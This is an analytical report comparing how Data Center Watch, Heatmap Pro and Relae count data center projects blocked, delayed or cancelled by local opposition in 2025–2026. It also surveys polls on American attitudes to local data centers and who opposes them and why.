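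Data Center Watch's 2024 count is a useful check because its researchers were already searching for blocked projects in May of that year. They listed five projects blocked in 2024, close to Heatmap Pro's six cancellations. Even if the two lists had no projects in common, they would total only 11. If cancellations did not increase in 2025, both groups must have missed most of those in 2024.

The two groups' counts agree less well for early 2025. Data Center Watch found 8 blocked projects in the second quarter, according to Taft's WIRED article, while Heatmap Pro's figures leave only 4 cancellations for the whole first half. The definitions differ a little, but Heatmap Pro probably also missed some cases while it was setting up its tracker. If so, the jump in the middle of the year was less abrupt than it looks. Adding only those missed cases would also raise the 2025 total, making the increase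 over 2024 larger.

Other evidence suggests that the acceleration was real. Data Center Watch, which was well established by then, also found that opposition activity accelerated sharply in the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Starting a new tracker can produce a one-time jump in the numbers, but *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that cancellations were still rising, long after the tracker started.

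The many articles that repeat Heatmap Pro's numbers add no further support for the claim that cancellations quadrupled. Gutierrez, Bisnow, CRE Daily and Uptime Institute took the annual figures from Heatmap. Bisnow also described the rise from 6 to 25 as "nearly tripled", although 25 is slightly more than four times 6.

An independent test would search the same official records for both years. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains one partial method. Nearly all data centers have backup diesel generators, which often need a state air permit, so researchers can find projects in permit files even if no newspaper has covered them. These files would help count proposals but would miss many cancellations, because developers often give up before applying for an air permit. Planning commission agendas and minutes would be a better source for those.

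Cancellations almost certainly rose in 2025, but "at least doubled" is a safer claim than "quadrupled". If Heatmap Pro found all the cancellations in 2025 but only two-thirds of those in 2024, the true increase was from 9 to 25, or 2.8-fold. If proposals also grew by half, cancellations per proposal rose 1.9-fold, which is still a big change for a single year.

### What the 40% rate covers

Heatmap also estimated that about 40% of data centers facing sustained local opposition are eventually cancelled. Like Data Center Watch's 66%, this rate covers only contested projects, which made up 99 of the 770 planned (13%). If all 99 faced sustained opposition and 40% were cancelled, that would be about 40 projects, or 5% of the total. Other projects may fail for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of power or tenants.

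The rate is lower than Data Center Watch's partly because it excludes delays. It also depends on the word "sustained", which has no obvious cutoff. If a Facebook group gives up after one hearing and the county approves the data center, a researcher could reasonably say the opposition wasn't sustained. Excluding such cases raises the rate because they are defeats for the opponents.

Heatmap Pro's other figures imply that it did leave out many contested projects. It counted 33 cancellations from 2023 to 2025, which is 40% of about 83 projects. But the 33 cancelled projects and the 99 still in dispute add up to 132, which gives a cancellation rate of 25%, and counting any projects that went ahead despite opposition would make it lower. Heatmap Pro may have excluded projects with weak opposition, those still in dispute, or both.

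Undecided projects make any cancellation rate uncertain. Suppose that of 100 contested projects, 20 have been cancelled, 30 have gone ahead and 50 are undecided. The cancellation rate is 20% of all the projects but 40% of the decided ones. The final rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the other 50 are cancelled.

Many of the real fights were new. In early 2026, Heatmap counted about 123 projects that had met opposition in sparsely populated Republican areas, including 95 added to its list in the previous six months. By April, according to Energy Central, Heatmap Pro's database contained more than 270 contested data centers nationwide. In San Marcos, 11 months passed between the planning commission's first refusal and the council's last one.

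CRE Daily treated the 40% as a forecast, writing that up to 40% of the 99 contested projects were at risk of cancellation. That assumes the new fights will go like the ones that have already finished, and those may not be typical. A developer can end a fight in a day by withdrawing, while an approved project may face lawsuits and disputes over power lines for years. So the recent fights that finish first will include a disproportionate number of cancellations.

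## What have the counts shown since, and why do they differ?

The groups behind the two January reports have kept counting, and the climate consultancy Relae has started counting too. All three found more trouble for developers in 2026 than a year earlier. But their dollar totals can differ by a factor of two or three, and one count fell in the spring of 2026 while another hit a record that summer.

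Data Center Watch found at least 48 projects worth $156 billion blocked or delayed in all of 2025, its lead analyst, Miquel Vila, told Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* report counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, the most in any quarter so far. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch announced its second-quarter report, the latest, in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Its last two reports came out two to three months after the quarter ended, so third-quarter figures should be due in December.

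Heatmap Pro still counts only cancellations. In May 2026, Heatmap reported at least 20 for the first quarter, representing more than $41.7 billion of investment and at least 3.5 GW of electricity demand. On October 6, Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put the total since January at $260 billion or more, with about $130 billion of that in the third quarter.

Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, is the consultancy that published Gutierrez's study. It sells advice to companies and urges developers to consult communities earlier, so it gains from developers' worries about opposition much as the other two do. In *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, Johnson (2026) reported that Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 a year earlier. McLaren gives their value as $64 billion. The summary above Johnson's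 article gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, which must mean billion, since that quarter alone accounts for $64 billion.

| Period | Data Center Watch (blocked or delayed) | Heatmap Pro (cancelled) | Relae (stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 projects, $98 billion | – | – |
| July–September 2025 | – | – | 7 projects |
| All of 2025 | 48 projects, $156 billion | 25 projects, 4.7 GW | – |
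| January–March 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion | 20 projects, $41.7 billion, 3.5 GW | – |
| April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | – | – |
| July–September 2026 | Not yet out | About $130 billion | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| January–September 2026 | – | At least $260 billion | – |

Some of these numbers match by coincidence and are easy to confuse. Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter of 2026 and Heatmap Pro's for the third quarter are both about $130 billion. Relae's $64 billion is also the total in Data Center Watch's first report, from May 2025.

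### How much of 2025 was one quarter

The second quarter of 2025 accounts for 63% of the value in Data Center Watch's total for that year, although Data Center Watch called the second half a turning point. If the annual figure counts each project once, the other three quarters together added 28 projects and $58 billion.

Data Center Watch's page on 2025 gives the total as $152 billion in one place and $156 billion in another, a difference of less than 3%. Vila gave Fortune the $156 billion figure.

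Data Center Watch counted 56% more projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, but their total value was 17% lower.

### What changed in Heatmap's October report

Heatmap presented the $260 billion as evidence that local opposition had cost developers much more than people had realized. It seems to have kept the same definition of a cancellation, but its sources changed. Heatmap Pro compiled the May figures from press accounts, public records and project announcements, and the October figures from a new survey of public records and financial information.

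The financial information probably helped price projects whose cost the press had not reported. According to Heatmap, only about 60% of data center projects have a disclosed investment figure, and disclosure is less common early on, when a project is most likely to fail. Heatmap said its new total was larger than other estimates but still likely an undercount, which suggests that it left out projects with no known price instead of estimating one. If 60% of the cancelled projects had prices and the rest were just as large on average, the true total would be about $433 billion. The unpriced projects may well be smaller, so this is only a rough guide.

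The October report also fits poorly with the earlier figures. Subtracting the third quarter's $130 billion from the $260 billion leaves about $130 billion for the first half of the year. If the first quarter's total was still $41.7 billion, cancellations in the second quarter came to about $88 billion. But Data Center Watch found only $68 billion in that quarter, even though its figure also includes delays.

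Heatmap Pro may have raised its first-quarter total after finding more prices. Data Center Watch may also have left some second-quarter cancellations out of its count. TechSpot reported that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large data centers Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. If the list includes only newly tracked projects, it would leave out older proposals cancelled that spring. The two groups' figures for the half-year are compatible, with about $130 billion cancelled and about $198 billion blocked or delayed.

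Heatmap also reported that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, up from its earlier estimate of 40%. This rate has the same problem with undecided projects as the earlier one. It also looks high next to Heatmap's dollar figures. In October, about $1 trillion of planned investment still faced sustained or meaningful opposition, nearly four times the value cancelled so far that year. Larger projects may be cancelled less often, or the rate may leave out many ongoing fights.

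### Why one tracker had 75 projects and another had 20

For the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch counted 75 projects and Heatmap Pro counted 20 cancellations, and both published dollar totals. If the 75 projects include all 20 cancellations at the same dollar values, Data Center Watch counted 55 projects, worth about $88 billion, that Heatmap Pro did not.

Most of the 55 were probably delays, which Heatmap Pro leaves out. The headline total in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones.

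Delays may not explain the whole gap. In the second quarter of 2025, 8 of the 17 projects with a known label, or 47%, were blocked. The same share of 75 projects would be about 35, compared with Heatmap Pro's 20. The two counts agree only if the blocked share fell to 27%. It could have, because lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums that quarter, and the uncertainty may have delayed projects without ending them. Otherwise, Heatmap Pro missed about 15 cancellations or attributed them to something other than local opposition.

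Deciding whether local opposition stopped a project often takes judgment. Fortune (2026) described a 250 MW data center whose developer abandoned it in 2026, blaming zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings. A researcher could count this as a victory for the residents, who may have helped bring about the zoning changes, or accept the developer's explanation. In such cases, Relae includes a project if organized opposition was clearly present and decisive in context, even when the developer gives a business reason.

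The number of cancellations counted also depends on how hard researchers look. By February 26, 2026, Uptime Institute had identified 4 cancelled projects that year and 4 more that were unlikely to go ahead. If Heatmap Pro's 20 cancellations were spread evenly over the first quarter, about 13 had happened by then.

### Projects without a price

Data Center Watch's dollar totals leave out projects without a public price, but Relae estimates the missing prices. Gutierrez explains that if a developer disclosed only the electrical capacity, the researchers multiplied it by $12 million per megawatt. If they had only the floor area, they used $1,750 per square foot. They didn't convert acreage because spending per acre varies too much.

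For example, Data Center Watch gave no dollar value for Amazon's project in Warrenton, Virginia. Relae listed the project's floor area as 220,000 square feet, which comes to $385 million under Relae's formula.

For larger projects, the choice of published figure can matter more than whether to estimate. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer Balico proposed a data center campus with a 3,500 MW gas plant. Relae recorded the full plan at $8.85 billion. Balico had also disclosed a first phase of 300 MW, which would be worth $3.6 billion at Relae's standard rate.

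Gutierrez's study lists disclosed sizes or size ranges for 26 projects, estimates for another 10, and no usable size for 11. These add up to 47, as does the study's breakdown of outcomes, although the study covers 46 projects. The extra one may be the project in Cascade Locks, Oregon, which the researchers excluded because it ended in 2023 but may not have removed from every tally.

### Small projects and missed projects

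Relae only tracks data centers of at least 100 MW and those that the developer describes as serving AI. This lowers its count of projects, but it can't explain why Relae's dollar total for the third quarter of 2026 is only half of Heatmap Pro's. At Relae's own rate per megawatt, a data center just below 100 MW costs about $1.2 billion. Heatmap Pro would have had to count at least 55 such projects in that quarter to account for the $66 billion difference.

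Delays can't explain the difference either, because Relae's 16 projects all ended in a refusal, a zoning ban or a withdrawal. Heatmap Pro must have found large cancellations that Relae didn't count, or put higher prices on the same ones. Both are plausible, because Heatmap Pro continuously monitors officials, regulatory filings and local media, and it had just searched financial records for prices. Relae only counts projects with enough public documentation to confirm what happened, and Gutierrez says its list is incomplete.

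All the lists probably miss some cases. The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects* cites an activist, Bryce Gustafson, who said more than a dozen projects had failed to get permits in Indiana. Relae's list had only seven in the state over more than two years, including any that had just stalled. Relae may have left out some of the projects Gustafson counted because they were too small or because their developers had reapplied.

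The three counts also aren't independent. Relae's researchers took some of their candidate cases from Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro, then checked each case themselves. When Relae confirms a cancellation, that is useful evidence that it happened and that residents played a part. It is much weaker evidence that the other two trackers found most of the cancellations, because a case they both missed was less likely to reach Relae's list.

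### The same project in two quarters

The largest cancellation in Heatmap Pro's first-quarter count was the $13.5 billion project near Port St. Lucie, Florida. It lost a key planning board vote in October 2025. The developers withdrew their application in February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed state regulation of AI. Heatmap Pro counts the project once, in the quarter when it ended. Under Data Center Watch's definitions, it could count as delayed in the last quarter of 2025 and as blocked in the first quarter of 2026.

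If Data Center Watch lists such a project in both quarterly reports, adding the quarters counts its $13.5 billion twice. One headline collected in Data Center Watch's September briefing is about "nearly $200 billion" of projects, which appears to be the sum of the first two quarters of 2026. That total is right only if no project appears in both. Relae avoids some double counting by counting a project once if the developer withdraws it from one level of government and refiles it with another.

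Researchers also have to decide how to count a project that recovers after a setback. Fortune reported that construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against it. A researcher who recorded the vote as a block and never corrected the entry would have overstated the total investment stopped by opponents by $16 billion.

Corrections can also move cancellations from one quarter to another. CRE Daily wrote in January that Heatmap Pro's count had peaked in the third quarter of 2025. In May, Heatmap wrote that the first quarter of 2026 had broken a record set in the fourth quarter of 2025. Heatmap Pro may have found more cancellations from late 2025 since January, or CRE Daily may have made a mistake. The third and fourth quarters had only 21 cancellations between them, so one or two late additions could have changed which was higher.

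### Why the average project shrank

The average value of the projects on Data Center Watch's lists has fallen by about two-thirds, from $4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.5 billion in the second. As a result, the total value for the second quarter fell 31% between 2025 and 2026, even though the number of projects more than doubled.

The average value of a disrupted project depends heavily on a few giant campuses, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that opponents have moved on to smaller targets. In Data Center Watch's first report, the 13 projects with a listed value averaged about $5 billion. Without the three largest, the average was $1.4 billion, which is close to the 2026 averages, so the typical disrupted project may not have changed much. The second quarter of 2025 probably just included more giant campuses. The number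 of projects is therefore a better guide than the dollar total to how often residents succeed.

Heatmap Pro's figures are consistent with this. The 20 cancellations it counted in the first quarter of 2026 averaged $2.1 billion, or $1.5 billion without the Florida project. The 16 projects Relae counted in the third quarter averaged $4 billion, but its rules exclude most small data centers.

Projects with no disclosed value also lower Data Center Watch's average, since they add to the number of projects but not to the dollar total. If only 60% of the 45 projects in the second quarter of 2026 had a disclosed value, those 27 would average $2.5 billion. But 2025 probably had projects without a disclosed value too, so they explain the fall in the average only if they became more common. That could have happened if Data Center Watch got better at finding small or early proposals.

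### Has the backlash peaked?

Data Center Watch's count is the only one that has clearly fallen. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, it dropped by 40% in projects, from 75 to 45, and by 48% in dollars. If each of those 120 projects had been equally likely to be counted in either quarter, the first quarter would have had 75 or more only about 4 times in 1,000. A single moratorium can delay several projects at once, which makes large swings more likely, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

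The drop may be partly seasonal. Most state legislatures meet early in the year, and lawmakers filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026. By the second quarter, many sessions were ending. Compared with the second quarter of 2025, though, the count rose from 20 projects to 45. Opponents also kept organizing. TechSpot reported that Data Center Watch had identified 843 opposition groups, and Vila told Bloomberg that new ones were still forming.

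Heatmap Pro's data show that the value of projects cancelled in the third quarter of 2026 was about the same as in the first two quarters combined and exceeded the total for 2025. The new survey of prices makes it risky to compare the third quarter with the $41.7 billion that Heatmap reported in May, but the October article compares quarters within the same dataset. A few giant projects could still account for much of the increase. The number of cancellations rose most clearly between the first quarter of 2025, when there were at most 4, and the first quarter of 2026, when there were 20.

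Relae's count also rose, from 7 projects to 16. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence, because if each of the 23 projects had been equally likely to fall in either period, 16 or more would have fallen in the later one about 5% of the time. Relae's running total suggests a sharper rise. Gutierrez put the value of projects stopped or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026 at $172 billion at most, or about $6 billion a month. The total of $271 billion reported in November implies an increase of at least $99 billion by the end of September, or about $22 billion a month. Some of that increase may come from older projects that Relae added or repriced.

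The figures that run through September 2026 show no sign of a peak, and the only count that fell ends in June. Data Center Watch's third-quarter report will help clarify the trend, but state policy could distort its figures. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a statewide pause on connecting data centers to the grid in the summer of 2026. Heatmap left many of the projects stalled by state moratoriums out of its total. If Data Center Watch counts them as delayed, its numbers could jump even if local opposition has not grown.

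Moratoriums adopted before anyone proposes a data center could lower every count, because trackers cannot list a project if the developer sees the moratorium and never applies. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August 2026 after developers had approached neighboring towns, although nobody had proposed a data center in Harpersville.

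## Who opposes data centers, and what do they object to?

Harpersville and other places acted before anyone had applied to build a data center. Data Center Watch found that a rumor of one was sometimes enough for residents to organize, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026).

More often, a group forms around one proposal. Data Center Watch's first report describes the typical group as a small number of people with no formal legal structure, who find each other through social media, petitions and word of mouth. They write letters and speak at public meetings. One such group, Don't Dump Data in Peculiar, fought the project in Peculiar, Missouri. These groups have little money, but their members are residents, and local officials tend to listen to them. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center practice at the real estate firm JLL, counted seven or eight recent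 deals in which opponents went door to door, handed out shirts or put up yard signs, according to Fortune (2026).

Other opponents were already active on different issues, including local chapters of national environmental organizations, such as the Sierra Club and Clean Water Action, and civic groups like the Manassas Battlefield Trust in Virginia. These organizations often have paid staff and can afford to sue. Citizens for Fauquier County filed three lawsuits over Amazon's project in Warrenton, Virginia, including one over emails the town had withheld.

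In Virginia, environmental, conservation and homeowner groups founded the Data Center Reform Coalition in 2023 to coordinate their work. By early 2025 it included 41 organizations in the northern part of the state.

Opponents share methods through coalitions and also ask environmental and consumer groups for help. Fortune reported that some of these groups were getting calls every day. Such help matters most in rural areas that have never had a large data center. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Fortune that inexperience there makes hearings more heated and harder for developers and politicians to manage.

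National organizations have also joined the opposition. Common Dreams' *230+ Environmental Groups Call On Congress to Impose Moratorium* covered a joint appeal for a national halt to new data centers. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organization NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups. Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a proposed $100 billion data center project in Utah, claimed that Chinese entities fund the national groups. Experts told Rogelberg that there was little evidence of this and that the opposition was organic.

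### How many groups are there?

Data Center Watch's count has grown almost sixfold since its first report:

| Date | Opposition groups | States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 142 | 24 |
| June 2025 | 188 | Not given |
| December 2025 | 396 | 42 |
| March 2026 | 833 | 49 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 843 | Not given |

The researchers count groups that have no membership list or bank account, groups that aren't fighting a particular data center, and even some that oppose new power plants. A Facebook page run by a few neighbors therefore counts the same as an organization with lawyers.

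Data Center Watch also counts allied groups separately. It found 42 groups in Virginia, 30% of its first national total. Many of these are probably among the coalition's 41 member organizations, since the two numbers are so close.

Some of the growth may come from a wider search, since the first count covered only 28 states. Data Center Watch may also have used the word "active" more loosely in the later count. In the second quarter of 2025, it counted 188 groups but said that only 53 were active that quarter. It described all 833 groups in the first-quarter 2026 count as active. If it used the word consistently, the number of active groups rose almost sixteenfold in nine months.

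The count then barely changed in the second quarter of 2026. On its page for the first quarter, Data Center Watch now says only that the number of groups "more than doubled" from the end of 2025. That would put the first-quarter count at 793 or more and the second-quarter increase at no more than 6%. New groups could still have been forming if others disbanded after winning or losing.

None of this explains the "125% surge" in the title of the report on the second quarter of 2025. The number of groups had risen by 32% since the first report, and the number of blocked or delayed projects was 25% higher. The surge may refer to petition signatures, which the second-quarter report mapped alongside the groups, but this is only a guess. The first report found about 31,000 signatures since 2022, so a 125% increase would have brought the total to about 70,000. Data Center Watch's summary doesn't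 give such a figure.

Signatures have increased since then, with Data Center Watch counting more than 235,000 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But signing an online petition takes a few seconds, and signers may live far from the site.

Three organizations that oppose or want to restrain data center construction counted 268 local opposition groups on Facebook, with more than 360,000 members in 37 states, according to OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026). They said that membership had quadrupled since December 2025. The average group would have about 1,300 members. Some people surely belong to several groups, and others join only to follow the news, so 360,000 overstates the number of activists.

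### What opponents say

Data Center Watch's histories of the 16 projects on its first list show what people objected to in 2023 and 2024. Eight of the histories mention noise. Four mention water, and four mention some worry about electricity, though only the one for Cascade Locks, Oregon, mentions higher utility rates. Three mention the height or appearance of the buildings, two mention property values, two mention historic sites, and none mention AI.

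The order of objections is different in Heatmap Pro's larger 2025 review. According to CRE Daily, water came up in more than 40% of the contested projects, and energy use, electricity prices and noise were also frequent complaints. The difference may arise partly because the short histories on the first list omit some objections. Location may also play a part. Nine of the 16 projects on that list were in Virginia, often near homes, where people had reason to worry about noise, and water may matter more in the places where developers have gone since.

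National polls can show what people think before a developer proposes a data center near them. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports an April 2026 survey in which opponents explained their position in their own words. Half mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Fortune (2026) reported that the answers about resources included the loss of farmland, and that about 22% of opponents mentioned quality of life, which includes traffic. A similar share gave economic reasons, such as higher utility bills or the use of taxpayers' money.

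People agree with far more objections when a pollster lists them. In July, Morning Consult polled 2,202 registered voters for the advocacy group ARI, asking about six possible effects of data center construction. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) shows that higher electricity bills, deals made without public input and subsidies of unknown cost each concerned 77% of them. Heavy water use concerned 74%, and industrial noise 73%. The results are too close together to rank the concerns, and they probably reflect the general mood more than any one concern.

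Secrecy comes up in the ARI poll but not in Gallup's summary of its open-ended answers. People outside a local fight are unlikely to think of nondisclosure agreements unprompted. For those involved, secrecy can make every other objection harder to answer, because they can't check a promise about water or power if they don't know who will use the building.

Distrust also affects the argument about utility bills. Lorraine McAvoy, who lives near a proposed data center in Wake County, North Carolina, said of the cost of infrastructure improvements, "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

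### How many Americans are opposed?

Most national polls in 2026 found that a majority would oppose a data center near them, but the share opposed varied a lot. The widest gap was between two polls from the same week in August. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro found 75% opposed, while ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) put opposition at 46%. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that wants more data centers built.

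Much of the variation between polls comes from how they treat people without a firm opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that a quarter of respondents neither supported nor opposed a local data center. In Gallup's March poll, very few respondents took neither side. The last column below shows the results among only those who took a side. That column includes the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), which surveyed more than 3,200 adults.

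| Poll | Date in 2026 | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March | 71% | About 25% | About 74% |
| University of Virginia | June | 65% | About 17% | About 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| ITIF | August | 46% | 26% | 64% |

The spring polls by Gallup and Annenberg had nearly the same result on this measure, although they had appeared to be 22 points apart. ITIF's result is still low. Its pollster asked 2,007 adults about ten kinds of development, from housing to wind farms, and described this one only as "a new data center", while Gallup and the University of Virginia told people the data center was for AI. Heatmap Pro polled 2,045 registered voters, who may differ from adults in general.

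Support seems to be higher when pollsters describe data centers more favorably. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that data centers power the internet for remote work, education, telehealth and streaming. Of those voters, 16% strongly favored a data center in their community, compared with 7% in Gallup's poll.

Whatever the exact level, opposition has risen quickly. Heatmap Pro's figure rose from 42% to 75% in a year. Strong support in its polls fell from 13% to 4%, according to TechRadar (2026). Annenberg's 12-point rise took about four months and was well outside the margin of error. The Pew Research Center asked about specific effects in January and again from July 20 to August 9, when it surveyed 10,548 adults. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, gives these results:

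| Data centers are "mostly bad" for | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

Quality of life rose the most, by 19 points. The most recent poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, came out on November 23. Its 57% is lower than most of the summer results, but it comes from a different pollster, so it is weak evidence that opposition has started to fall.

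Only 8% of opponents live near a data center, according to an advisory firm's report cited by Fortune (2026). This doesn't mean that neighbors are less likely to object, since they would be as likely as anyone else to be opposed if 8% of all Americans lived near one. But most opponents are relying on what they have read or heard. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few people claimed to know a lot about the subject.

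### Only in my backyard?

In its first report, Data Center Watch cited a survey in which most Americans supported building data centers in general but were skeptical of projects in their own communities. That gap has since narrowed. In late August 2026, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found that 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country, while 20% thought they were good for it.

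A February poll for the advocacy group Climate Power tried to separate general opposition to data centers from opposition only to local ones. According to *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 52% of respondents did not support building data centers near any residential area. Another 8% had no general objection but would not support one in their own community, so people with only a local objection were a small minority of the opponents. But the general question was about data centers near homes, and some of the 52% might have accepted one far from any residential area.

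Americans also dislike data centers more than other large buildings. In ITIF's poll, supporters of a local warehouse outnumbered opponents by 21 points, while opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by 20. When asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% of respondents preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center. Gallup found that 71% would oppose a local AI data center and 53% would oppose a local nuclear power plant.

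### How much of this is about AI?

Seb Wride of Public First, which ran ITIF's poll, argues that opposition to data centers reflects "growing concern about AI in general". In the poll, 42% of respondents said America should build more data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% said it should not. For training AI models, 31% said yes and 33% said no.

People may also expect an AI data center to be bigger and to use more water and power, so the comparison doesn't isolate their feelings about AI. Offices are a better test because they use little water or power. Support for office space for a new AI laboratory exceeded opposition by 5 points. The margin for an ordinary office complex was 10 points, even though that question was about the respondent's own community, where people tend to be pickier. This suggests some hostility to AI itself, but the difference is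 small.

Annenberg's surveys give reason to doubt that growing dislike of AI explains the recent rise in opposition to local data centers. Opposition jumped between the spring and the summer, while views of AI hardly changed. The share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer. People could, however, have begun to connect data centers with a dislike of AI that they already had.

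Annenberg also found that heavy users of AI were about as likely to oppose a local data center (60%) as people who never used it (64%). Opposition could still be linked to the belief that AI will harm the country. Heavy users were 25 points less likely to expect this harm. If people who expect it are 30 points more likely to oppose a data center, opposition among heavy users would be only about 7 or 8 points lower, which is hard to distinguish from the 4 points that Annenberg found in a sample of 1,320.

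Attitudes to AI probably help explain who is opposed. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed. But the same research found that resources were the top worry, and when respondents chose between data centers, water use mattered most, ahead of permanent jobs. In Gallup's open-ended survey, AI accounted for most of the opposition that was not about resources, pollution, quality of life or economic costs.

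### Republicans and Democrats

Data Center Watch's first report found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. The higher Republican share doesn't show that Republican officials were more likely to object, because most large projects were in Republican-leaning states. If 65% of the officials in those districts were Republicans, for example, Republicans would have been less likely than Democrats to publicly oppose a project.

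Among the public, Democrats are more opposed to data centers than Republicans are. Annenberg found that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed a local data center. In Gallup's poll, majorities in both parties were opposed, but 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. In a July poll for Politico, 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

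In January, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of Democrats already thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 31% of Republicans. On home energy costs, the gap was only 11 points. Public First found that support has fallen most among Democrats since then. The opposition can still fairly be called bipartisan, but the gap between the parties may be growing.

Democratic officials tend to talk about the environment, and Republican officials about tax breaks and the strain on the grid. Vila told Rogelberg that Republicans also object to a lack of transparency and to changes in a place's identity. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans differ less. When the University of Virginia asked people to explain their views, "water" and "power" were the most common words among opponents in both parties.

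Other divisions are less consistent. Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30 (70%), but Gallup found no meaningful difference by age. It also found none between urban and rural residents, although many of the large new projects are in the countryside. Women were more likely than men to be strongly opposed (55% to 43%).

### Who wants them?

In Gallup's poll, 55% of supporters mentioned jobs, by far the most common reason, and 13% mentioned tax revenue. The University of Virginia found that supporters most often used the words "jobs", "community" and "future".

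Few local people stand to gain a great deal from a data center. A landowner who has sold a developer an option gets the full price only if the developer goes ahead. Members of building trades unions can get construction work. Officials may see a way to pay for schools and roads without raising residents' taxes, as in Matthews, North Carolina, where a proposed data center would have funded half the city's budget.

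This last benefit could reach everyone in a county, but it is hard to rally people around it. In January, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* (2026) found that 23% thought data centers were mostly good for local tax revenue and 12% thought they were mostly bad. Another 27% were not sure, a larger share than for any other effect in the survey. A household that might save a little on taxes also has less reason to attend a hearing than one that expects noise from the cooling fans.

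Companies have tried to make their own case for data centers. In a Meta television advertisement described by NBC News, a longtime resident of Altoona, Iowa, praised the company's data center for bringing different kinds of jobs to the town. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, also pointed to jobs and tax revenue, and promised that data centers would cover the full cost of supplying their power, including transmission. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, makes a national argument: "Data centers are to AI what highways were to the automobile."

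So far, these arguments have persuaded only a minority. The Answer San Diego's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a June poll of 2,585 registered voters, 24% wanted local governments to encourage data centers for the jobs, tax revenue and digital economy, while 62% wanted them to be cautious.

Money might change some minds. The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate, given to every resident, would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, which would cost $240 million in a median-sized county. At $12 million per megawatt, that is 20% of the cost of a 100 MW data center but 2% of the cost of a 1 GW campus. A $10,000 rebate would raise support from about 17% to nearly 60%, if people did what they told the pollster. But 22% of the non-supporters wanted more than $1 million each, and people who feel that strongly are the most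 likely to come to the hearing.

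## How well founded are the main objections?

Most opponents of data centers don't live near one, so the popularity of an objection is weak evidence that it is true. But researchers can check opponents' claims about bills, water, noise, pollution and public money. They have studied electricity bills the most. The results look contradictory, mainly because researchers measured prices in different places and years.

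### How a data center changes other people's bills

Part of a household's electricity bill covers energy, meaning the fuel and running costs of power plants. In some regions, another part covers capacity, which is what the grid operator pays plants to be available during the hours of highest demand. Most of the rest covers transmission lines and local wires.

In a competitive wholesale market, the operator runs the cheapest plants first, and the last plant it needs sets the price that all of them receive. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a literature review for Columbia University with funding from Google.org, describes this mechanism. If a data center forces the operator to start a more expensive plant, the price also rises for the power that homes were already using.

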